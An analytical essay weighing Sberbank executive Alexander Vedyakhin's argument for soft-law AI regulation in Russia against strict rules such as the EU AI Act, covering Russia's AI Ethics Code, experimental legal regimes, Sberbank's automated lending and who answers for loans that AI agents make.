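# Alexander Vedyakhin on AI regulation: soft law versus strict rules

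## Who is Alexander Vedyakhin, and what are the two ways of regulating AI?

Alexander Vedyakhin is first deputy chairman of the management board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of the country's main AI developers. He also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, a Russian association of technology and industrial companies that includes Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. He has publicly argued that bans and heavy rules like Europe's would make Russia lose its place in AI.

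Vedyakhin leans towards regulating AI through soft law rather than strict rules. Soft law means rules of conduct, such as codes and recommendations, that carry no legal penalty. Strict rules are binding laws that ban some uses of AI or set duties for others, with penalties for violations. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

### His posts, and what Sberbank stands to gain or lose

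Vedyakhin has spent most of his career at Sberbank. ESG Congress' *Alexander Vedyakhin*, a conference biography, begins with a cashier's job at the Volgograd branch, where he worked from 1999 to 2008. He then held senior posts at Sberbank in Ukraine and at the Turkish bank DenizBank. From 2015 to 2018 he was chief risk officer of the Sberbank group, and his division included the AI laboratory. He has been first deputy chairman since June 2018, and Vedomosti's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), an interview of 26 November, still gave him that title.

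The start of his second post, as chairman of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, is harder to date. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him in that role in December 2024, when the Alliance launched an international network of similar bodies. In March 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) quoted him as saying it had 17 member companies and more than 100 organisations in its industry clubs. The Alliance drew up Russia's voluntary AI Ethics Code, first signed in 2021. *Список компаний* (AI Alliance, 2024) gives the Alliance's purpose as developing members' skills together and speeding up the use of AI in education, research and business, and does not include oversight of AI.

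Four facts about Sberbank explain why his opinion counts for more than a typical executive's.

The finance ministry holds 50% of Sberbank's capital plus one voting share, according to AK&M's *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles*. TASS reported that Herman Gref, the chief executive, told reporters in February 2026 that Sberbank had paid 786.9 billion roubles in dividends in 2025, half of it to the treasury. He put the budget's total receipts from the group, including taxes and other payments, at over 1.3 trillion roubles. A rule that made Sberbank less profitable would therefore cost the government money too.

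Sberbank also builds AI, including the GigaChat family of language models, which competes in Russia with Yandex's YandexGPT. In *Customer-oriented approach vital in AI-driven economy, says Sberbank CFO* (Chugueva and Zhang, 2026), the bank's finance chief, Taras Skvortsov, said it spent about 100 billion roubles on AI research and development in 2024 and planned to invest 350 billion by 2026. Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025) described Sberbank as a traditional lender that had turned into a technology conglomerate.

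Sberbank also uses AI on a very large scale in lending. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China, Vedyakhin said that the bank issues all its loans to individuals automatically, according to V Gorode N's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026). AI also helps to assess corporate borrowers with a combined loan portfolio of 5 trillion roubles. AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) adds that at the end of 2025 the bank made its first corporate loan with no employee involved between application and decision. Even so, Vedyakhin said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) work without human control in a few per cent of processes. All these figures come from Sberbank's management, which has an interest in promoting them.

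Sberbank and its partners also help shape AI policy. "The Alliance played an important role in drafting the bill on artificial intelligence," Vedyakhin told the Chinese outlet Sina Finance in July 2026, in remarks published by the AI Alliance (2026), whose own summary calls the role "key". He added that heads of member companies sit on the presidential AI task force and lead its main working groups. In March 2025, the Alliance appointed a director from the economy ministry, Valeria Vorobyova, who had overseen work on the national AI strategy there.

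Vedyakhin speaks as a developer whom strict rules would bind and as someone close to the people who would write them. He is about as well informed as anyone in Russia about how a compliance duty would affect a lending system. But he is an interested party on whether the public needs that duty, so his view on that question needs support from other sources.

### One credit-scoring model under different rules

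A bank's credit-scoring model illustrates the differences. It uses facts about an applicant, such as income and past debts, to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Vedyakhin told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in June 2026, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, that such a model does not need to handle rare dialects or cite poetry. But even a modest model can do harm if, for example, it learns from old loans that people in certain districts default more often and starts to refuse reliable applicants who live there.

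Under soft law, the bank has signed a code under which it should avoid discrimination and assess risks before it uses AI. A refused applicant can complain that the bank broke the code, but she cannot get it fined. The bank risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some favour from the state. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, point out that signing Russia's code can bring real advantages if the government makes it a condition of support for AI projects. A voluntary code with that condition attached has some force, at least for companies that want that support.

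Self-regulation means that companies in an industry write their own rules and oversee compliance. Here the lenders might agree on a common test for unfair refusals and appoint a panel to check one another's models. A bank that failed could lose its membership, but a refused applicant would depend on a panel of bankers being willing to rule against a bank. Self-regulation overlaps with soft law, but soft law can also come from outside the industry, as when a ministry issues recommendations without penalties.

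An experimental legal regime, often called a regulatory sandbox, is a Russian arrangement that lifts certain rules for named participants for a limited time so that they can test a technology. If the bank wanted to train its model on records that data-protection law forbids it to combine, the government could suspend that provision for this one bank and watch the results. If the new records made refusals fairer, parliament might change the law for everyone. The regime can lift only existing rules, so it needs a body of binding law to work from, and it does not by itself protect the applicants from the wrong district. Their protection depends on the conditions of the trial. Buryaga and colleagues note that Russian law now provides for liability insurance and for a commission to investigate harm that AI causes during a trial.

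Under strict rules, the bank must check its data for discriminatory patterns before it uses the model. It must also keep records and give a member of staff the means to oversee the decisions. A regulator can demand the paperwork and fine the bank. The applicant doesn't have to rely on the bank's goodwill, but the bank pays for the checks even if its model was never unfair.

### The EU AI Act

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements get stricter as the risk of the use rises, so the same technique may be banned in one setting and face no new rules in another. The European Commission divides AI systems into four risk tiers. The fines below are maximums, taken from the summary of Article 99 by Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts.

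| Tier | Examples | What the Act demands | Starting date | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | A ban | 2 February 2025 (one further ban: 2 December 2026) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High risk | Credit scoring, sorting of job applications, robot-assisted surgery | Duties before sale and during use | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
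| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026, with some labelling duties later | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new | None | None |

A company that gives the authorities false or misleading information risks a further fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

There are nine bans, none of them on ordinary banking. Besides social scoring and manipulation, they cover AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities and AI that predicts whether an individual will commit a crime. Four others cover bulk collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras, emotion recognition at work and in schools, sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected characteristics, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual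 images of people without their consent, began to apply this month.

Credit scoring falls in the high-risk tier. The provider of such a model will have to assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory outcomes, log the system's activity, and document for the authorities how it works. The provider must also give clear information to the bank that uses the model and design it to allow human oversight. The model must be accurate, robust and secure against attack. After launch, the provider must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

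The Act's preamble, in the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people, not companies. If Sberbank did its business in the EU, its automatic loans to individuals would come under the high-risk duties but could continue with safeguards. AI that assesses corporate borrowers would not be high-risk on this ground. The Act doesn't bind a bank that lends to Russians in Russia, but for Vedyakhin it is a warning about what Moscow might copy.

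The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models like GigaChat. Since August 2025, these providers have had to meet transparency and copyright rules in the EU. For the most capable or widely used models, they must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

The EU has since delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to technical standards and official guidance that were not ready in time. Critics can fairly read the delay as an admission that the first schedule was too demanding. It is weaker evidence against the duties themselves, because the Omnibus kept their core and added a ban.

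### Neither rules nor no rules

Most governments have settled somewhere between leaving developers alone and passing an AI Act. Buryaga and colleagues, three researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, compared Russian policy with official strategies and codes from countries including the United States, China, India and Britain. They distinguish three approaches that can work without a general AI law: soft law, experimental legal regimes, and technical regulation, meaning standards that specify how to build, test or describe a system.

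Russia has adopted many such standards. One sets out methods for evaluating the robustness of neural networks and is largely a translation of an international text. A standard like that would help the bank find out whether a trivial change in an application turns the credit-scoring model's answer from yes to no. It would not settle how much unfairness is acceptable, which is a political question. Vedyakhin has publicly supported work in this area. At Sberbank's AI Journey conference, he announced a plan by the AI Alliance to standardise and evaluate machine-learning models.

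All three approaches can be combined with strict rules, as they are in Europe. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, and the Omnibus adds another at EU level. Voluntary codes of practice help companies to comply, and developers of low-risk systems may regulate themselves. Russia had no general AI law when Buryaga and colleagues wrote in 2025, but its laws on information and personal data already applied to AI systems. A working group had also drafted a bill much closer to the EU's approach than to Vedyakhin's. It would set risk tiers, ban systems of unacceptable risk and require operators of high-risk systems to have insurance.

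The survey by Buryaga and colleagues still gives Vedyakhin some support. They find that most countries prefer soft law, with the EU as the exception, and they want binding rules to be introduced gradually. But because the survey compares documents, it cannot show that companies behave better, or that AI develops faster, under one approach than the other. Buryaga and colleagues also cite China's ethical guidelines as an example of the soft approach, whereas Vedyakhin told Reuters in December 2024 that both China and Europe were losing ground through excessive regulation (Inside Telecom carried the interview as *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions*).

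Vedyakhin supports some rules for AI. In Khaleej Times' *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025), he called for a "stimulating regulatory environment" and for common AI norms among the BRICS group of emerging economies. By July 2026, according to a paraphrase in V Gorode N, he saw the lack of an adequate legal framework as one of the obstacles to AI agents and wanted controls and legal norms to develop alongside the technology.

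Vedyakhin argues that bans and heavy obligations, if imposed while AI is still taking shape, will stop Russian companies from experimenting and make the country lose its chance to be among the leaders in the field. He thinks Russia should rely for now on voluntary ethics, freedom to experiment and rules that business helps to write.

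## Why does he oppose strict rules, and does the argument hold?

Vedyakhin made his fullest case in an interview that Reuters published on 12 December 2024. He said technology would stop developing if Russia took away the right of its scientists and big companies to experiment. "As soon as bans appear, we may start losing the race in artificial intelligence," he warned, in the text carried by Inside Telecom. He said that in Russia "people are not punished for experimenting", and he thought that the longer this lasted, the better the country's chances of being among the leaders.

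Reuters paraphrased, rather than quoted, his view that China and especially Europe were losing their advantage in AI through excessive regulation. He hoped that Russia would keep its own rules supportive. In his quoted remarks, he named neither the EU AI Act nor any particular Chinese rule, so it is unclear which rules he meant. Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* went further than he did, since he had told Reuters that Russia was behind and could improve.

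His remarks add up to an argument with five premises. The numbering is not his, and he only hints at the last one.

1. Countries are in a race to develop AI, and Russia is close enough to the front for its policy to matter.
2. Developers make progress by experimenting, and they experiment less if the state may punish their mistakes.
3. Bans and heavy duties take away the freedom to experiment.
4. China and especially Europe have regulated heavily and are losing ground because of it.
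5. The mistakes that come from free experimenting do little harm.

Therefore Russia should avoid bans and heavy rules for as long as it can.

The argument does not hold in this form. The claim about China and Europe is weak, and the claim about harm has almost no support. A narrower version holds, which is that heavy duties imposed too early can slow down a country already short of computing power.

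### How far behind is Russia, and why?

In the December 2024 interview, Vedyakhin said Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China "on a range of parameters", in Reuters' wording, and that this could change quickly. Reuters also cited the Global AI Index from the British company Tortoise Media, which ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil. The index measures something different from Vedyakhin's estimate because it covers implementation, innovation and investment, so a country with a respectable language model can still rank low.

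He gave Reuters the same range, six to nine months, in a November 2025 interview published by The Kathmandu Post as *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*. By his own estimate, eleven months of permissive rules had not narrowed the gap. This doesn't support his argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because keeping pace with the two leaders under sanctions would be an achievement and his forecast of a better ranking was for 2030.

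A colleague, Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI development at Sberbank, later gave a less flattering figure. He told the state news service Vesti in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind the Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. Both executives' figures are rough guesses and don't establish a trend. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) rejects the idea that Russia is a runner-up at all.

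Vedyakhin has explained several times why Russia lags in AI, and AI rules are not prominent in his explanations. In December 2024 he said that Western governments had aimed their sanctions at Russia's computing power. In November 2025 he said he expected the gap in computing to grow, and that American and Chinese companies had "a strong head start with plenty of money, experts and computing power". In June 2026 he told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that any rival to the American chip maker Nvidia would struggle, because all existing language models work with Nvidia's programming software, CUDA. Frolov also named access to advanced chips as the main cause of the lag.

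In late November 2026, Vedyakhin told the Chinese outlet Ifeng Finance that to be technologically independent, a country needs computing infrastructure, data, skilled people and a suitable regulatory environment as well as its own language model. But when he then described what would hold back a country that had a model, he named only computing power, specialists and data.

A good reply to these objections is that Moscow can't lift American export controls, but it can decide what its own laws demand of developers. Russia also has to make up for missing chips with ingenuity. "What we can't achieve with sheer numbers, we achieve with skill," Vedyakhin said in November 2025. In the 2024 interview he had already ruled out competing in giant data centres and proposed concentrating on smart models like Meta's Llama. By June 2026 he was arguing that the next step was to compress models, since users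 needed solutions at a reasonable cost, not billions of parameters. Engineers find ways to use less computing power by trying many things, most of which fail. A rule that made each attempt slower or riskier would hurt a country with few chips more than one with plenty.

This is the strongest form of his argument, but it makes regulation one factor among several, and probably not the largest. Sberbank's own actions suggest the same. During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, its chief executive, Herman Gref, discussed buying Chinese-made chips for GigaChat, as Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported. The finance chief, Taras Skvortsov, told Chugueva and Zhang that the bank had unveiled Russia's first optical processor for AI, meant to speed up training and save energy.

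Vedyakhin said that Russia has learned to make sovereign AI because of restrictions, a line the Russian newspaper Kommersant used as its headline on 1 December 2026. He presumably meant sanctions. The remark is awkward for his view that restrictions halt technology, though sanctions and regulation differ. Engineers facing a chip embargo can look for substitutes, but a ban on a particular use of AI rules that use out. A duty to test a credit-scoring model for discrimination is somewhere in between, since engineers can look for a better model that passes.

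### Would strict rules stop the experiments?

It is hard to dispute that people who fear punishment experiment less. Whether strict rules make researchers afraid depends on the stage of development at which the rules start to apply. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. If Russia copied the Act with these exemptions, Sberbank's researchers could still train and discard as many models as they liked.

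The bans are also narrower than his warning suggests. A company barred from using emotion recognition on its staff can still train a language model or automate its lending.

His worry is more convincing for the duties on high-risk systems. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new scoring model refuses fewer reliable borrowers. The bank cannot fully tell from old records, because they don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. At some point it must try the model on real applicants, and under strict rules it would have to document and assess the model first. If this added two months to each trial, the bank would run fewer trials, and some of the lost ones would have led to fairer lending.

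But mistakes in trials on real applicants hurt people other than the developer. Vedyakhin's only words on this in the 2024 interview were, "If some mistakes occur, it is not something terrible with serious consequences." He said this right after remarking that Russia does not punish experimenters, so he probably meant that a mistake has no terrible consequences for the person who made it. On that reading, he was describing how Russia treats developers and did not address the people on whom they try their systems. If he meant that the mistakes themselves are harmless, he gave no evidence for it. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, however, he spoke of fields where errors are expensive, as V Gorode N reported.

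The relaxed view seems right for a chatbot that draws a fish in a fur coat when someone asks for the Russian salad called "herring under a fur coat", which is Vedyakhin's example of a foreign model's ignorance. It doesn't apply to a bank that issues all its loans to individuals automatically.

### The puzzle of China

Vedyakhin said that China is over-regulated but six to nine months ahead of Russia. He placed China level with the United States, whose rules he did not criticise, and Russia, with the freedom he praises, behind both. In June 2026 he told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that a sovereign model would at first be "slower and not as smart" as its leading rivals, and one of the three he named was China's DeepSeek. Light rules alone do not put a country in front. Buryaga and colleagues found that the vast majority of countries have opted for soft law, and very few of those are near the front.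 Vedyakhin could answer that China would be further ahead with fewer rules, which may be true, but his comparison is not evidence of that.

Eleven days after the Reuters interview appeared, he seemed to praise Chinese regulation. Xinhua Silk Road's *Russia's Sberbank learns from China's AI dev. experience* (2024) reports that he said China combines strong self-regulation with precise regulatory control, which, the article adds, allows the industry to grow fast. News agencies paraphrased both this remark and the one about excessive regulation, so either agency may have sharpened or softened what he said.

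The two fit together best if he approves of how China regulates but thinks it regulates too much. On this reading, China mostly leaves companies to govern themselves and applies binding rules only at chosen points, so the industry has room to grow even if some of those rules are stricter than necessary. Europe compares poorly because its general law covers the whole economy. It is also possible for a country to grow fast while losing part of its lead.

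China's rules partly support this reading. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. The rules are strict and carry penalties, but they concentrate on public release and on services that could influence opinion.

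He did not say which Chinese rules were excessive, or to whom China was losing its advantage. More seriously for his argument, if precise binding control is compatible with fast growth, a country does not start to lose the race as soon as bans appear, because the effect depends on what it bans. Courtesy may also explain part of the difference, since he was talking to China's state news agency about companies that Sberbank visits and hopes to learn from.

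### Has the AI Act slowed Europe?

The AI Act can hardly have done much of the damage that Vedyakhin saw in Europe in December 2024. It had been in force for four months, and its first bans did not apply until the following February. Companies may have held back because they expected its duties, or older laws may already have burdened them.

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, raised a similar concern in his report on EU competitiveness. Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024) quotes him calling the Act's ambitions "commendable" while warning that it overlaps with the EU's data-protection law and may contradict it in places. He saw a risk that legal uncertainty would shut European companies out of early AI innovations, and that researchers would face heavier burdens than their rivals elsewhere. This is the most respectable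 support for Vedyakhin's view of Europe. But Draghi was describing a risk, which suggests making the two laws consistent.

Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations on the Act among EU governments as Spain's AI minister, called it an "absolute lie" that the law was killing innovation. She said the United States had promoted this claim to discourage investment in Europe and make start-ups there cheaper to buy. Even if she is right about the motive, the claim could still be true. Her better point was that people will not adopt AI widely until they trust it. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office, agreed. Only 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023, and she wanted the share to rise to three quarters. She thought rules would create trust and trust would stimulate innovation. In late 2024, both this view and Vedyakhin's warning were still forecasts.

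Sioli's argument is stronger against Vedyakhin now than it was then, because Vedyakhin now describes the race differently. In November 2026 he told Ifeng Finance that the key question for the BRICS countries was who could turn AI into higher productivity sooner, rather than who developed a model first. In that kind of race, a country gains if its businesses and citizens are willing to use AI. Some rules may make them more willing, and Vedyakhin himself has named the lack of adequate rules as an obstacle to AI agents.

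Two other people in the *Science|Business* article are more useful witnesses, since neither wrote the Act or enforces it. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, found a "kernel of truth" in the complaint and feared real harm to parts of the field. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network said that AI companies were leaving London and Paris for San Francisco "almost weekly". He attributed this to capital, customers willing to try new products, a concentration of talent and better chances of selling the company or its shares, rather than to regulation. The departures from London support his explanation, because Britain had left the EU before the Act existed. But Parsons added that even light regulation looks heavy to founders who could move to a country with none.

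None of these people offered a measurement. A proper test would compare European companies with similar companies elsewhere, before and after the duties began. Researchers can attempt this for general-purpose models, whose providers have had duties since August 2025, but not yet for the high-risk duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus concedes

They will have to wait because the AI Omnibus (formally the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

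Russian officials have drawn a broader conclusion from it. In September 2026 Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Vesti that strict rules had slowed technology in Europe and that Europe was now discussing their repeal. The Omnibus, however, postpones rules rather than repealing them.

The Omnibus supports Vedyakhin's argument on timing. If Russia's parliament had copied the Act in 2024, it would probably also have set deadlines before the technical standards were ready, with fewer specialists to write those standards. But the Omnibus counts against him on bans, because it added the ban on sexual images made without consent, aimed at "nudification" apps. European lawmakers evidently saw no contradiction between giving developers more time and banning a product outright, and it is hard to think of a useful experiment that this ban prevents.

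The delay also weakens the claim that European regulation has already failed, because companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk duties.

### A developer arguing against rules on developers

One objection is that Vedyakhin would oppose strict rules whether or not his argument holds, because they would affect Sberbank's business. Skvortsov told Chugueva and Zhang that Sberbank's AI investment would concentrate on GigaChat and on uses that include credit risk assessment. European-style duties would apply to both GigaChat and credit risk assessment.

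This is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false. If a duty to document every model would stop engineers from trying new ones, that is true whoever says it, and the people who build the models are likely to notice first. His opponents have interests too. Artigas negotiated the Act, and Sioli's office enforces it. Hoos agreed with Artigas that American companies profit from the story of a Europe that stifles innovation, but he still thought the story was partly true.

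Strict rules would not necessarily be bad for Sberbank either. A bank of its size can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so they might protect it from new competitors. In December 2024 Vedyakhin told Reuters that investment in Russian AI start-ups was growing and would in time break up a market that Sberbank and Yandex dominate. If he is right, a Russian AI Act might hurt those start-ups more than his bank.

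His interest matters most on the question of harm, because Sberbank gains from successful lending experiments, while refused applicants suffer much of the harm from failed ones.

It matters even more when developers help to write the rules. On 26 November 2026 Putin said that Russia needed legal norms for AI agents, including limits on their powers and a list of actions they may not take without a human. According to Kommersant, he wanted digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on the rules and propose them to the government. Outsiders can test an argument Vedyakhin makes in an interview, but it is much harder for them to notice what his colleagues and competitors have left out of a draft.

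## What would stand in place of strict rules, and does it work?

The AI industry wrote the main text that would stand in for strict rules, the AI Ethics Code. The AI Alliance drew it up with researchers and public institutions, and with the state's support. According to the Alliance, its members at the time (Yandex, MTS, VK, Sber, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund) signed the code on 26 October 2021. A deputy prime minister and the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff attended the ceremony.

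More than a thousand organisations have signed the Code, but there is almost no public evidence that it changes what they do. Experimental legal regimes have more force, because the state sets their conditions, but each covers a few companies for a few years. Neither fully settles who pays when an AI system makes a bad decision, and in July 2026 Vedyakhin named fear of liability as the barrier to AI agents.

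### The AI Ethics Code

The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, a presentation for possible signatories, lists six principles. People's rights and interests come first. Developers and users of AI must recognise their responsibility, and humans always answer for the consequences. Companies should use AI where it benefits people, put the development of the technology above competition, and be as open and truthful as possible about AI's abilities and risks.

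The Code applies only to civilian systems, and only to ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations do not already settle. Its scope therefore narrows whenever parliament legislates on one of those questions.

The Code's principles are broad, and its detailed wording is often cautious. Its Russian text requires signatories to take steps to ensure that their data and algorithms do not cause *deliberate* discrimination. The bank whose credit-scoring model refuses reliable applicants from certain districts has arguably complied, because it did not intend to discriminate. The Code also recommends methods for detecting discrimination by race, sex, age, social and economic status and other traits, which might expose the problem if the bank chose to use them. But if a company openly declares different rules for different groups of users, those rules do not count as discrimination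 under the Code.

The clause on disclosure similarly advises signatories to tell people that they are dealing with AI when human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and to let them end the interaction. A human should be able to cancel the system's socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". One clause, closer to strict rules, calls for state control over the use of "strong" AI, meaning universal systems, but gives the state no means of exercising that control.

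To join, an organisation applies to the Code's implementation commission, which enters its name in a public register. The organisation should then appoint an ethics officer, preferably within two months, and may set up an internal ethics commission for disputed questions.

### What the commission can do about a breach

The commission handles applications, keeps the register and issues recommendations, for instance on the transparency of algorithms. The Alliance runs its secretariat. Anyone who has come across an unethical use of AI can submit a request on the Code's website, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, and expect a reply. One of the commission's working groups is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply.

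The Code contains no penalties. Under it, the commission cannot fine a company, order compensation or make anyone withdraw a model, and there is no procedure for expulsion. The commission could presumably tell a signatory that it had fallen short. The nearest thing to a sanction is that a ministry might then take this into account when handing out support, as the Code allows.

The commission's chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director of Sberbank. The commission also includes people from Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, universities and the legal profession, so Sberbank does not decide alone. But a borrower who complained about Sberbank's model would still be complaining to a commission chaired by a Sberbank manager.

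The website has recommendations, answers to common questions and many notices of signing ceremonies, but no finding against a signatory. Perhaps nobody has broken the Code in five years, but it is at least as likely that few people know they can complain, or that the commission handles complaints privately.

### What the signatures show

At the Code's launch in 2021, Vedyakhin argued that it was needed to build trust. He said that AI makes some decisions independently and that it is not always obvious how. Building trust was therefore the common task, and it was "impossible to accomplish without establishing rules for ethical use". The head of the EU's AI Office later defended the AI Act in much the same way, though the Act, unlike the Code, carries penalties.

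A year later, AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* reported 113 signatories. Vedyakhin said then that the Alliance had become the most important platform for open dialogue between companies in the market, and that he was glad new signatories were joining the commission and helping to develop ethical standards. In 2023 a headline on the Code's website attributed to him a count of more than 200. The total reached 820 in September 2024 and 1,294 by April 2026.

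More than half of the 820 joined on a single day. AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations signed on 18 September, most apparently through two trade associations. Those that joined this way became "associate" signatories, which declare that they adhere to the Code but take no part in the commission or the network of ethics officers.

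A signature does not show that a company has appointed an ethics officer, tested a model for bias or dropped a project. In its presentation, the Alliance tells businesses that joining will strengthen their reputation as reliable developers and help them communicate their position to the state. A company could sensibly sign for either reason without changing anything it does. Outside audits of signatories' systems, or a comparison with similar companies that never signed, would provide better evidence.

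Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS on the day of the launch that companies and the government needed practical processes to follow the declaration, and that without them a code would hardly change life for the better. But she argued that self-regulation is an important stage before government regulation, because ethical norms are hard to turn into rigid rules and law has to lag behind technology.

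On this view, a code is partly a way to try out rules before they become law. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova made a similar point at the mass signing in 2024, suggesting that the Code's norms might become the basis for federal laws. In his Reuters interview that December, Vedyakhin instead emphasized that people who experiment should not be punished.

### Codes for medicine and finance

The Alliance has since presented a separate code for AI in medicine and health care, with a signing ceremony in April 2025. The website has a notice of the ceremony but nothing on whether hospitals or developers comply.

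The financial code comes from a more powerful body, the central bank, which supervises Sberbank. It was sent to financial institutions in July 2025 and is based on human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) describes the code as advisory, but a bank may hesitate to ignore advice from its own supervisor. Stanislav Korop, then acting head of the central bank's financial technology department, called soft regulation "the most appropriate option for the Russian market at the current stage".

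Under this code, financial institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse. But Herman Gref expects Sberbank to issue all loans to individuals and 75% of loans to companies without human involvement by the start of 2027, according to АГН «Москва»'s *Сбер планирует выдавать кредиты физлицам только через ИИ с 2027 года*. For the right to refuse to mean much, Sberbank would have to keep some loan officers so that customers who refuse AI can still get a loan.

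The available information about compliance comes from the regulator. Bank of Russia (2025) reported in November that one in five financial organisations used AI, and named monitoring of compliance with the code as one way to build confidence. Six months later, Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) stated that the market "already follows" the recommendations. It gave no figures, and it summarised a consultation in which market participants had taken part. The central bank may have good evidence from its supervision. If so, publishing that evidence would do more for confidence than the collection of best practices it planned for 2026.

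In February 2026 Gref said that losses were 60% lower under automated processes than under manual ones, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). If this is right, the models benefit Sberbank. But the figure does not show whether refusals were justified, because a bank can also cut its losses by turning away more people, including some who would have repaid.

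### Experimental legal regimes

An experimental legal regime can suspend a law, which a code cannot do. Under the federal law of July 2020 that created these regimes, a company starts with a proposal. It identifies the provision that prevents its plan, drafts the rule it wants to follow instead, and sets out the risks and the measures of success. The economy ministry examines the proposal and consults the regulators concerned, the security services and business representatives. If the proposal passes this review, the government issues a decree with the special rules and an end date. The central bank takes the lead on tests in the financial market.

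Participants report on their results during the trial, and a company that breaks the conditions can lose its place. Afterwards officials assess whether the special rules should become ordinary law. If nobody extends the regime or changes the law, the old provision applies again on the day the regime expires.

The best-known Russian case is the driverless lorries on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. Parliament had written the country's traffic law for vehicles with drivers, so a voluntary code could not have put the lorries on the road. The government approved a legal regime for them in October 2022, and in June 2023 they began to carry commercial freight, with a test engineer in the cab. This was a real result, but it is weaker evidence that the lorries are safe without the engineer, who was there to prevent the accidents that would have revealed their faults.

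Parliament added the liability insurance and the commission of investigation in 2024. The insurance gives an injured person a better chance of being paid. Without the commission, the company running the trial would hold most of the evidence about what its system did.

Vedyakhin does not appear to have called for these regimes by name. Buryaga and colleagues make the case for them more clearly. The regimes only partly fit his wish for freedom to experiment. He praised a country that leaves experimenters alone, but under these regimes officials choose and monitor the participants and set conditions.

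### Who answers for a loan that no employee approved?

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Vedyakhin said that almost anyone could now create an AI agent in ordinary language, without programming. V Gorode N quoted him as saying, "Technology is no longer a barrier. The barrier is fear of liability." The Russian word he used, *otvetstvennost*, covers responsibility as well as legal liability, so he may have meant a manager's fear of blame as much as a company's fear of lawsuits.

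Vedyakhin told the Chinese portal iFeng that errors are most serious in health care and in complex production chains, where an agent's decision has to be compatible with physical safety. V Gorode N reported Sberbank's estimate that only a few per cent of companies used autonomous agents with a real economic effect.

Vedyakhin used lending as his example in an interview with another Chinese outlet, GeekPark, which the AI Alliance published under a headline about "controlled autonomy". He said an agent that books the wrong tickets does little damage, but an error costs many times more when an agent issues a loan. He then cited the first corporate loan that Sberbank made without an employee. Any control over that agent must have come from limits people set beforehand or checks they made afterwards.

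If such an agent mistakenly lends to a company that cannot repay, Sberbank loses money, and so does the state as its main owner. If the agent refuses a sound company, that company may lose a contract while it looks for another lender.

Under the AI Ethics Code, a person or legal entity, in this case Sberbank, must always answer for the consequences of an AI system, and signatories may not pass this responsibility to the system. But the Code leaves it to existing Russian law to determine who can be held liable. The refused company could complain to the commission and might get a sympathetic reply, but the Code creates no right to compensation.

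An experimental legal regime would be needed only if an existing rule blocked the agent, such as a requirement that an employee approve every loan. The central bank could then lift the requirement for Sberbank for a limited time. In return, it could cap the size of the loans and let refused companies ask for a human review. Sberbank would still be responsible for the agent, but an investigation could establish what went wrong, and insurance might pay for some of the harm.

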